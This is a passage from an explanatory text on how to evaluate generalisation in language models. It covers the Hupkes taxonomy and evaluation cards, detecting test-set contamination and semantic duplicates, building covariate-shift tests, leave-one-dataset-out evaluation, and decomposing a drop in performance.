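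The property τ can even depend on the model. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) re-split two hate speech datasets by latent features, the numbers a model computes internally for each text. The results suggest that these splits come close to a model's worst case, but no single surface property of the texts clearly predicted how difficult a split would be. A low score on such a split is therefore a warning, but it does not show which texts to worry about.

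### Shift locus

Hupkes and colleagues describe a model's development as up to three stages. Pretraining starts from initial parameters θ₀ and produces θ̂. Training or fine-tuning starts from θ̂ and produces θ*, and the test uses θ*:

pretraining: p(θ̂ | pretraining data, settings, θ₀)

fine-tuning: p(θ* | fine-tuning data, settings, θ̂)

testing: p(y | x, θ*)

The taxonomy represents pretraining and fine-tuning as probability distributions because the same data and settings can produce different parameters. To support a claim about the training method rather than a single model θ*, researchers therefore need to test models from several runs, as the hundred copies of BERT showed.

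In the classic train–test locus, the researcher trains a model in one stage and tests it on shifted data. In the fine-tune train–test locus, the model has already been pretrained, so it may succeed on the shifted data because of what it learned during pretraining. In both cases, the researcher needs to know only the smaller dataset they used for training, not the huge pretraining corpus.

In a pretrain–train study, the data change between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the test data come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Such a study can show that pretraining helps with a new task, but not that the fine-tuned model will withstand a further change. In a pretrain–test study, researchers test the pretrained model directly, usually by prompting it. Any claim about generalisation then depends on what the pretraining data contained. Studies with multiple loci cover shifts at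 every stage.

### An evaluation card for one study

Hupkes and colleagues also proposed evaluation cards, small tables in which authors mark the values of each experiment on the five axes. Their website has a form that produces the card.

A recent study makes a good example because its tests need different marks. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on a small number of natural language inference examples from either MNLI or SNLI, another large crowdsourced dataset. They then scored each model on seven other datasets. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples, averaged 96.1% on SNLI's test data over three runs. On three of the other datasets it averaged 86.0% (MNLI), 58.8% (HANS) and 49.7% (PAWS), where chance was 50%. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of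 their words but often differ in meaning.

This is one way to fill in a card for those three tests:

| Axis | SNLI → MNLI | SNLI → HANS | SNLI → PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical, intrinsic | practical, intrinsic | practical, intrinsic |
| Generalisation type | cross-domain | robustness | robustness |
| Shift type | covariate | covariate | full |
| Shift source | natural | generated | generated |
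| Shift locus | fine-tune train–test | fine-tune train–test | fine-tune train–test |

*Motivation.* Boglioni and colleagues call performance on new distributions essential for deployment, which is a practical motivation. They also question whether one good score shows that a model has avoided spurious features, which is an intrinsic one.

*Generalisation type.* MNLI includes fiction, letters and telephone calls, so "cross-domain" fits the first column. A reader could also argue for "robustness", because Hupkes and colleagues discuss poor transfer between inference datasets under that heading. Models that rely on shared words score poorly on PAWS, as they do on HANS.

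*Shift type.* SNLI and MNLI share a definition of entailment, so by convention the shift is covariate. The shift to PAWS is less clear, because PAWS was built for recognising paraphrases, and a sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it. For example, "The red car stopped" entails "the car stopped" but does not mean the same thing. If such pairs occur, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. Hupkes and colleagues list PAWS as a covariate-shift test, which is right for a model that learned to recognise paraphrases. The same test set can therefore need a different mark when the training data change.

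*Shift source.* SNLI and MNLI were written for the same task, and neither was adjusted to contrast with the other. HANS and PAWS contain examples constructed to defeat a known shortcut.

The *shift locus* that the researchers studied is between the fine-tuning data and the test data. They were not sure whether OPT and OLMo2 had been pretrained on the test sets, and their checks were mostly inconclusive, though they found no sign of outright memorisation. A stricter card would add an assumed shift between pretraining and test.

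With this card, a reader can replace "OPT generalises" with the narrower claim that, after fine-tuning on SNLI, the model did well on inference examples from other genres but barely better than chance where word overlap was misleading. Authors still have to report scores, the number of runs and the size of the shift separately, because the card has no rows for them.

### What the review found

Hupkes and colleagues used the taxonomy to survey their field. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for titles and abstracts containing "generalisation", "generalise" or the American spellings. They manually removed papers that used the word in another sense or tested only on random splits, and excluded studies with more than one modality, such as text with images. One annotator labelled each paper on all five axes and a second checked the labels. If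 they could not agree, a third helped to decide. The preprint gives no figure for how often the annotators disagreed.

The preprint covers 619 experiments from 449 papers. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2023), classifies more than 700. All proportions below are based on the preprint's 619 experiments.

Cross-domain tests were the most common type, at over 30%, followed by robustness, cross-task and compositional tests. Practical motivations were by far the most common, while only 3% of experiments had a fairness motivation. Almost half of the experiments used natural shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. The locus of the shift was mostly between training and test data or between fine-tuning and test data.

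The vast majority of experiments involved covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues expected this, because current methods handle covariate shift most easily and it can occur between any two stages. They had not expected so many assumed shifts, most of which were in pretrain–test studies. The share of assumed shifts had risen over the preceding few years, which they call a movement "in the wrong direction" and attribute mainly to huge training corpora that are hard to analyse and often secret.

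Hupkes and colleagues also found mismatches between aim and method. More than 20% of the practically motivated experiments used partitioned or fully generated data, so it is doubtful how far their conclusions apply to models in use. Studies of compositional generalisation mostly used fully generated data, although their most common motivation was practical. Hupkes and colleagues knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

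Hupkes and colleagues found a different mismatch in cognitive studies, most of which trained a model from scratch and tested it. Adults in psychological experiments are more like pretrained models, because they have a lifetime of exposure to language that the experimenter cannot inspect. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that psychologists' methods for dealing with this could help researchers test models whose training data are unknown.

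### Do different sources give the same answer?

The review found very few studies that directly compared sources of shift, for instance by checking whether models that do well on generated data also do well on natural text. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) made such a comparison for compositional generalisation in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*. They trained six kinds of model and tested them on 18 splits of four datasets. COGS and SCAN are generated from hand-written rules, while GeoQuery and Spider contain database questions written by people.

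For each pair of splits, they computed the rank correlation between the two rankings of the six models, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Pairs of splits | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.22 |
| Both natural | 0.54 |
| Both synthetic | 0.22 |
| One natural, one synthetic | 0.19 |
| Same split, different random seeds | 0.76 |

Of the 153 pairs, only 10 had an agreement above 0.7, and many of the closest matches were between a compositional split and an ordinary random one. Rankings depended more on the underlying dataset than on the definition of compositionality. For example, the pretrained models T5 and BART had similar scores on COGS's compositional test (82.9% and 78.6%), but on a split of SCAN that tests new uses of the command "jump", T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

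The correlation of 0.54 is weak evidence that natural tests agree in general. It is based on six models, so a change in one model's rank can shift it substantially, and the natural datasets may agree partly because they pose similar tasks. The low agreement among synthetic tests is harder to dismiss, because retraining on the same split gave much more consistent rankings. The label "compositional" on an evaluation card therefore describes what a test is intended to measure, and two tests with that label may measure different things.

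### Objections to the taxonomy

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including overlap between some of their categories. For example, researchers might train a model on text by one demographic group and test it on text by another. The preprint treats such a study as cross-domain generalisation in one passage, but elsewhere discusses poor results for under-represented groups as a robustness problem. Overlap is hard to avoid on this axis because its values rest on different criteria. "Compositional" refers to an ability, "cross-language" to a relation between datasets, and "robustness" to an error that the model should avoid, so a single experiment can satisfy all three.

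Annotators classify a paper on the motivation axis by the motivation its authors give. Two teams could run the same compositional experiment, one to compare models with people and the other to improve a benchmark score, and the annotators would classify their papers differently. This helps readers check whether a paper's method fits its aim, but it also means that the frequencies on this axis describe how researchers justify their work, which may follow fashion or reviewers' preferences.

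The sample is also biased. Authors who work across languages often write "transfer" rather than "generalisation", and fairness papers may use neither word. Hupkes and colleagues concede that their search probably missed studies of both kinds, so the low counts are not strong evidence that researchers neglect these areas. The annotated list is public, and authors may request corrections.

A more serious limitation for measurement is that the axes are nominal, meaning their values have no order or distance between them. A test on slightly different news articles and a test on medieval letters could get identical cards. Researchers also usually cannot estimate how far apart two distributions of natural text are, so they often have to assign the shift type by judgement.

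Two tests with the same card can show very different gaps between models. Boglioni and colleagues also tested their SNLI models on SciTail, which consists of inference examples from science questions and would get the same card as the MNLI test. The largest OPT and OLMo2 models were two points apart on MNLI (86.0% and 84.1%) but sixteen points apart on SciTail (76.8% and 60.7%).

They also examined whether progress on one shifted test goes with progress on another. At many points t during fine-tuning, they recorded the held-out score and the score on each shifted test d, fitted a curve f_d that predicts the shifted score from the held-out one, and kept the remainder:

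e_d(t) = shifted score(t) − f_d(held-out score(t))

The remainder measures how much better or worse the model did than expected from its held-out score. They then correlated the remainders for each pair of tests and found no overall pattern. A pair that correlated positively for one model could correlate negatively for another. The experiments cover only one task and two model families, but for that task they are good evidence against using one shifted test in place of the rest.

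Lastly, the taxonomy comes from language processing, and its shift types miss a distinction that matters in other fields. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on a type of interpretable model, adopts this distinction from an evaluation framework called OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region of the input space that was absent from training. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses in the test data. The earlier test on red squares and blue circles is a correlation shift, while a test on triangles of a new size, for a model that has only seen small ones, is a diversity shift. Both are covariate shifts by the taxonomy's formula, but only the test on squares and circles is designed to expose a shortcut.

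Models that act need further distinctions, because their surroundings may change during a task. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by what changes, when it changes and how the change affects data and performance. The axes of Hupkes and colleagues do not cover timing within a task. Robotics researchers have their own taxonomy, which the section on policies describes.

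### Use since 2022

Some authors have used the taxonomy as intended. *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (2024), which studies how programs split words into pieces for language models, includes a completed card. The card lists practical and cognitive motivations, compositional and structural (specifically morphological) generalisation, covariate shift, fully generated data and a fine-tune train–test locus. *GenCodeSearchNet* (Diera, Dahou and colleagues, 2023) organises a benchmark for matching descriptions to computer code around three of the types: robustness, cross-language and cross-domain. The languages here are programming languages, so the taxonomy's terms can apply beyond ordinary text.

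GenCodeSearchNet won the best paper award at the first GenBench workshop, held in Singapore in December 2023. According to GenBench's *Proceedings of the Workshop* (2023), the organisers accepted 11 full papers on generalisation and 7 that contributed new tests. They planned a shared platform with a leaderboard and tests contributed by a wide community. A second workshop took place in Miami in November 2024. The archive page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* lists no later edition, and the latest news on the GenBench home page dates from July 2024.

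Researchers still cite the taxonomy, for instance in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026). But a citation is much weaker evidence of use than a completed card, and the cards have not become a standard part of papers that report generalisation results.

The name can now cause confusion, because *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents an unrelated tool for reporting AI evaluations. That tool sorts benchmarks into 18 categories, such as law, mathematics and robustness. The categories describe a benchmark's content but not how the test data differ from a model's training data, which a reader needs to know to judge a claim about generalisation.

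## Finding out how the test data relate to the training data

A web crawl used to train a model may contain some of the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and they call those questions leaked items.

In the earlier example, finding a red bowl is an out-of-distribution test because the training data contain red cups and blue bowls but no red bowls. Suppose someone posted the test pictures online with their answers, and a crawler copied the page into the training corpus. The same pictures would then be in-distribution for a model trained on that corpus. The model may answer correctly from memory rather than by combining a colour with an object, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

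Leaks also distort the comparison between held-out and shifted scores. Suppose that, without leaks, a model would score 90% on held-out data and 60% on a shifted test. If 30% of the shifted items leaked into the training data and the model memorised them all, its shifted score becomes 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100% = 72%. The drop shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the model looks more robust than it is.

### Searching the corpus for matching text

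The most direct check is to search the training corpus. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of open text, including two collections used to train language models (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three web crawls from early 2025. To check a test question, they look up the 50-character string that starts at each word. They call the question clean if less than 20% of these strings occur in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between.

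In DCLM-baseline, they found that 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, was dirty. The figure was 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, 0.2% for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and zero for several other benchmarks. For SQuAD they searched for the reading passage, so a match does not necessarily mean that the question leaked.

A language model then sorted the dirty items. Of those found in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false alarms, typically very short questions that also occur in unrelated text, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" Missed leaks are a bigger concern because the search is exact and case-sensitive, so a small change in wording can hide a copy.

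Whether a check finds contamination also depends on how long a match has to be. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a small language model, reports a statistically significant sign of contamination on one benchmark when a match required 13 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), but not when it required 20. Because the check covered many benchmarks, the one positive result may be due to chance.

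Even open data can be hard to search. Boglioni and colleagues found it harder than they had expected to check OLMo2's public training data for their test sets, because most methods need an enormous index. Building Xu and colleagues' index took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine.

Finding a test item in the training data shows that the model could have learned it, but not that the leak raised the model's score. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a simple check for this effect. The researchers removed the leaked items from the test set and recomputed accuracy, then did the same with 100 random sets of the same size. If accuracy falls further without the leaked items than without random ones, the leak probably helped. They found this for one training mix on one test set (p < 0.01), but concluded that contamination had no major effect overall.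 The check can mislead if the leaked items were already easier or harder than the rest.

Retraining without the matches avoids that problem but takes far more compute. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark (0.13% of 630 million documents) and retrained models with 1.34 billion parameters. Accuracy changed no more than it usually does between runs. This is good evidence that copied text doesn't explain the scores, though such a filter could miss paraphrased questions.

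### Semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate has the same content as a test item but different wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, a test may ask for a program that flattens a nested list when the training data already contain such a program with different variable names and comments.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such pairs in the open data of the language model Olmo 3, using all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, a language model then judged whether the nearest training texts were duplicates.

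They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried, including those that developers describe for recent models, would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

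The judge misses some duplicates and wrongly flags some non-duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified at least 96% of equivalent or exact pairs but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was part of the other. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Even a small error rate matters when each problem is checked against 100 candidates. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of being flagged. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. They regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. A more cautious figure for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single nearest text was a duplicate.

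The definition is also open to dispute because it includes training examples that pose a more general problem than the test example does. Learning a general method and applying it to a particular case is part of what people mean by generalisation. But a model that has practised the method on the same task has not shown that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### How far leaks raise scores

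*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) measured the effect of exact leaks by adding benchmark questions with their answers to the pretraining data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Questions that occurred four times raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and those that occurred 144 times raised it by 19. The model trained on 210 billion tokens in total and largely forgot the rarer leaks during training.

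That experiment used multiple-choice questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that require a written solution. They pretrained separate models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they jumped almost to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so a larger model might learn more from the same copies.

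Test data leaked during fine-tuning can have large effects in much smaller amounts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each benchmark, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%.

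Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on semantic duplicates of some problems helps models solve others. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, into two halves of 125 and wrote four duplicates of each problem in the first half. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples that either included these 500 duplicates or contained no duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the second half than those trained without them, even though the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the problems in that half.

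The researchers estimated the natural rate of four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples from MBPP, because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. They duplicated 125 problems at once, so 5% of the fine-tuning data resembled the benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models give stronger evidence because they improved with clean fine-tuning too.

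Leaked test items seem to raise scores on other items less when the leak happens in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted randomly chosen test items up to 256 times into the pretraining data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. On other items from the same benchmarks, these models mostly did no better than models trained without the insertions. The stage of training may explain some of the difference, since by the end of pretraining the models had forgotten items inserted only in the first quarter.

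If training on leaked items helps a model with the rest of a benchmark, deleting those items from the benchmark does not restore an out-of-distribution test. The model has already learned from examples of the same kind, so the remaining items are close to in-distribution too.

### Statistical tests for memorised text

When only the developer can search the training corpus, an evaluator can look for traces of it in the model. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, usually a higher one if it has trained on that text. The simplest test computes the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and treats an unusually low loss as a sign of memorisation. A refinement called Min-K%++ focuses on the least probable tokens.

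The Hubble models provide a fair trial of these tests because the inserted items were chosen at random. The table gives results for MMLU questions and the largest model. Each figure is the probability that the test ranks a random inserted question above a random question that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in training | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
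| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A negative result therefore rules out heavy repetition, but the training data may still contain a few copies. A few exact copies in pretraining tend to raise scores only a little. Semantic duplicates are a greater problem, because tests that depend on exact wording are unlikely to detect them.

False alarms have several causes. Simple or common phrases have a low loss whether or not the model has seen that particular text. An earlier benchmark for such tests compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cut-off date, but later researchers could tell the two groups apart using only dates and similar cues. Even word-for-word completion does not prove a leak. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of the chosen passages verbatim, although none had occurred verbatim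 in its training data.

Developers can do better because they control the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert a few test items a known number of times. The inserted items show what memorisation looks like in that particular model, and about ten are enough to calibrate a simple test. The developer can then estimate the score the model would have had without leaks:

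corrected score = average over items of [c × q + (1 − c) × y]

Here c is the estimated probability that an item leaked, q is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not.

The formula needs the term with q because dropping leaked items can bias the score. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and an uncontaminated model gets 90% of the easy and 30% of the hard ones right, or 66% overall. If 30 hard questions leak and the model memorises them, its score rises to 87%. Dropping those 30 leaves 57 correct answers out of 70, or 81%, which is still too high because most of the remaining questions are easy. The formula, with c = 1 and q = 0.3 for the leaked questions and c = 0 for the others, gives 66%.

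### Questions written after the training cut-off

A question written after the developer stopped collecting data can't have leaked into the training data in its exact form. This check needs only two dates, but a question that passes it for one model may leak into the training data of later ones. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, whose texts end in 2020 and 2022. In a crawl from January 2025, 3 of the 30 problems were dirty. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the dirty share rose from zero to 0.9% in the same crawl. Each new generation of models therefore needs new questions, written after the data cut-off of the last training stage, not just that of pretraining.

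A question's recent date doesn't guarantee that its content is new either. The writer may have taken it from an older web page, or it may mean the same thing as an old question. A new problem of a familiar kind tests generalisation within a distribution, which may be all the evaluator wants, but it doesn't test generalisation to new combinations or structures. A lower score on new questions is also ambiguous, because they may be harder than the old ones.

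### Rewritten and invented items

Evaluators can also write new questions or alter existing ones so that a memorised answer no longer helps. In 2024, people wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K to make GSM1k, and researchers made GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates and varying the names and numbers. Several models of the time did worse on the new problems, but these results don't show how current models would do.

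A large drop in score after a test is reworded, such as Schaeffer and colleagues found, is strong evidence of memorised text if the new version is no harder. A stable score is weaker evidence that there was no leak. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the original MuSR problems about as much as training on exact copies, so what a model learns from leaked problems can still help when the wording changes. This does not always happen, as a Hubble model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the originals.

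Evaluators can be more confident that test items are new if they invent the material, such as made-up words or the rules of an imaginary game. Published inventions soon lose this advantage. "Wug" is now a familiar example in writing about language, so an evaluator should make up new words and keep them off the web. Even then, only the words are certain to be new, because a model may have seen thousands of similar exercises with other made-up words.

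### Claims about models with unknown training data

If the training data are secret, evaluators can only assume a shift between the training and test data, and a high score is evidence only that the model can answer questions like those in the test.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may not need out-of-distribution generalisation if they can include all common tasks in the training data. They accept this as a legitimate aim but want developers to state it openly. Hupkes and colleagues likewise ask researchers who think generalisation is unnecessary in their setting to explain why.

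Failures usually support firmer conclusions than successes, because test questions that leak into the training data tend to raise scores. But leaks can also lower scores. Hubble models that had memorised questions in one format from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, did worse on the same questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

When the training data are unknown, researchers can follow Hupkes and colleagues' suggestion to borrow from experiments on people, such as those that ask them to inflect made-up words. The comparison is imperfect. A person who has never taken part in such an experiment has almost certainly never done this task. Researchers can be less sure of this with a language model, but they can sometimes search its training data, which is impossible with a person's memories.

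Hupkes and colleagues do not specify a procedure, but one transferable method is to control what a model learns during the experiment and compare the result with a control group. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with the Qwen models. They could not inspect the pretraining data, but the clean and contaminated runs started from the same model, so earlier exposure affected both. The difference between the runs was therefore due to the fine-tuning data.

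An evaluator could test compositional generalisation in the same way by fine-tuning a model on invented words for colours and objects, leaving out one combination. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same number of unrelated examples, would serve as the control. If only the first copy handles the missing combination, it must have used what it learned about the separate words. This would show that the model can combine new words, but not how it learned to combine words in general, which may have happened during pretraining.

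## Building a covariate-shift test and explaining the drop

Suppose a company trained a model to mark customers' emails as urgent or not urgent, using emails of up to 100 words, and wants to know how well the model will handle longer ones. A covariate-shift test can measure this, provided that the criteria for urgency stay the same.

### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses the property to shift, here the number of words. It should be the property that the claim is about, and preferably the only one that changes. Some benchmarks instead choose test data by its overall distance from the training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes one, BOSS, which uses the similarity in meaning between datasets to find the hardest combinations of training and test data. But if performance drops on such a combination, the evaluator can't tell which of the many differences caused it.

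The evaluator then divides existing data by the property or generates new data that have it. Some shifted examples should also be set aside for decisions such as how long to train, because tuning on the shifted test set would inflate the score. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, provides separate validation data for this purpose. For example, its wildlife photographs for training, validation and testing come from three different sets of cameras.

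The evaluator then has to confirm that the same input would get the same label on both sides of the split. If all the emails come from one dataset, a split by length passes automatically, because length depends only on the email itself. If the long emails come from another company, its staff may have applied the label "urgent" differently. One check is to mix emails from both sources, hide their origin and have the same people label them all. If the new labels contradict the original ones much more often for one source, the two companies probably followed different rules. Sometimes the evaluator can remove the disputed cases. Boglioni and colleagues left out all "neutral" sentence pairs, which are neither entailments nor contradictions, to avoid inconsistencies between the annotation policies of their inference datasets.

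The fourth step is a matched in-distribution test. The usual baseline is the held-out score on short emails, but long emails may be harder to classify even for a model trained on them. *WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the test inputs fixed and changing the training data. Ideally, a second model would train only on data from the test distribution, but there is seldom enough. A practical substitute is to train it on the original data with some examples replaced by ones from the test distribution, keeping the total the same, and to score both models on the same test set.

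With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short emails | Short emails | 94% |
| Short emails | Long emails | 80% |
| Short and long emails | Long emails | 90% |

Of the 14-point drop, 4 points remain when the model has trained on long emails, so they reflect the difficulty of those emails. The other 10 are the effect of the shift, though this may be a slight underestimate, because a model that has to fit both kinds of email may do worse on long ones than a model trained only on long ones.

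*WILDS* includes a real comparison of this kind, in which models detect heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Models trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones, while models whose training data included some North American fields scored 63.3%. Both scores are for North American photographs, so the 13.7-point gap can't be due to those photographs being harder, for example because the fields are densely planted.

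Sometimes a matched test shows that the shift did not cause the drop. The same researchers used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training models on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce these differences, so the researchers concluded that distribution shift was not the cause. They suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

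Finally, the evaluator compares the scores and gives a margin of error. For accuracies a and b on separate test sets of n and m examples, an approximate 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

With 1,000 short and 1,000 long emails, the margin of error for the 14-point drop is about 3 points. This margin covers only chance differences in which emails were in the test sets. Results also vary between training runs, so the evaluator should repeat the training.

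### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

When the training data come from several collections, the collection itself can be the property to shift. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the evaluator trains a model on every dataset except one, tests it on the missing one and repeats this for each dataset in turn. With datasets D₁ to D_K, this takes K models:

score_i = score on D_i of a model trained on all the datasets except D_i

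Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this method for classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is malicious or benign. The benchmark combined about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. The main classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its inputs were the numbers that the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes internally for each prompt.

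Fomin measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every malicious prompt scores above every benign one. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the score threshold above which the classifier labels a prompt malicious.

| Evaluation | AUC |
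|---|---|
| Held-out test sets from the training datasets | 0.997 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

The classifier puts 0.3% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order on held-out data and 8.8% on unseen datasets, an almost thirtyfold increase.

Cross-validation is the better baseline here. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every prompt therefore gets a score from a classifier trained on other prompts from the same dataset. This is a matched test, like the one with mixed emails, because the prompts are the same and only the training data differ. The held-out test sets came from only six of the datasets. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165 across all four.

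One likely reason for the drop is that six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. In a separate test, a classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, since removing the ones identified hardly changed the results.

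The AUC of 0.912 pools the scores from all 17 rounds, and pooling can itself lower AUC. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. Holding out 10,000 malicious prompts reduces their share of the training data to 41%, while holding out 10,000 benign ones increases it to 52%. A classifier that leans towards the more common class would then score the malicious dataset too low and the benign one too high. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrated the extreme case, where each round leaves out one example. On random data, where a fair AUC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

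Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias. An AUC calculated within one dataset avoids it altogether, because all the scores come from the same classifier. Across the six datasets with both kinds of prompt, these AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the pooled figure is a poor estimate of the AUC on any particular new dataset.

The test's difficulty also depends on how much the datasets have in common. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, occurred word for word in another dataset, so part of an "unseen" dataset could already have been in training. When Fomin held out all the datasets in a category at once, such as every benign source, the pooled AUC was 2.8 points lower than with one dataset held out at a time. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation does not check whether the people who compiled the datasets agreed on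 what counts as malicious. If they didn't, part of the drop is due to concept shift.

### Dividing a drop into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much of a performance drop comes from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in how labels depend on inputs. The evaluator needs a trained model and labelled examples from both the old and the new distribution, but the new examples can be too few to train another model.

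Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. For each input x, define two expected losses:

r_old(x) = the model's expected loss at x if correct answers follow the old p(y|x)

r_new(x) = the model's expected loss at x if correct answers follow the new p(y|x)

The model is the same in both r_old(x) and r_new(x), so if r_new(x) is higher, the answers at x have changed in a way that makes the model wrong more often.

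The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both the old and the new data. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared input distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new probabilities of an input, its probability under S is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero for any input that is missing from either side. Writing E_old, E_S and E_new for averages over inputs from the three distributions, the increase in error is

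E_new[r_new] − E_old[r_old] = (E_S[r_old] − E_old[r_old]) + (E_S[r_new] − E_S[r_old]) + (E_new[r_new] − E_S[r_new])

The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. To see what the parts mean, suppose the company trained its email model last year and tests it on this year's emails. Last year, half the emails were about passwords and half about bills. This year, half are about bills and half about deliveries, and the company has changed its rule for which billing emails are urgent.

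| Subject | Share of old emails | Error under old rule | Share of new emails | Error under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 50% | 2% | none | – |
| Bills | 50% | 8% | 50% | 15% |
| Deliveries | none | – | 50% | 21% |

The error rate is 5% on the old emails and 18% on the new ones. Only billing emails occur in both years, so S consists entirely of them, with an error rate of 8% under the old rule and 15% under the new one. The drop in accuracy is therefore

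(8 − 5) + (15 − 8) + (18 − 15) = 3 + 7 + 3 = 13 points

- *Harder shared inputs* account for 3 points. The easy password emails have gone, and the model already made more mistakes on billing emails last year.
- *Changed answers* account for 7 points, because the model still follows the old rule for billing emails.
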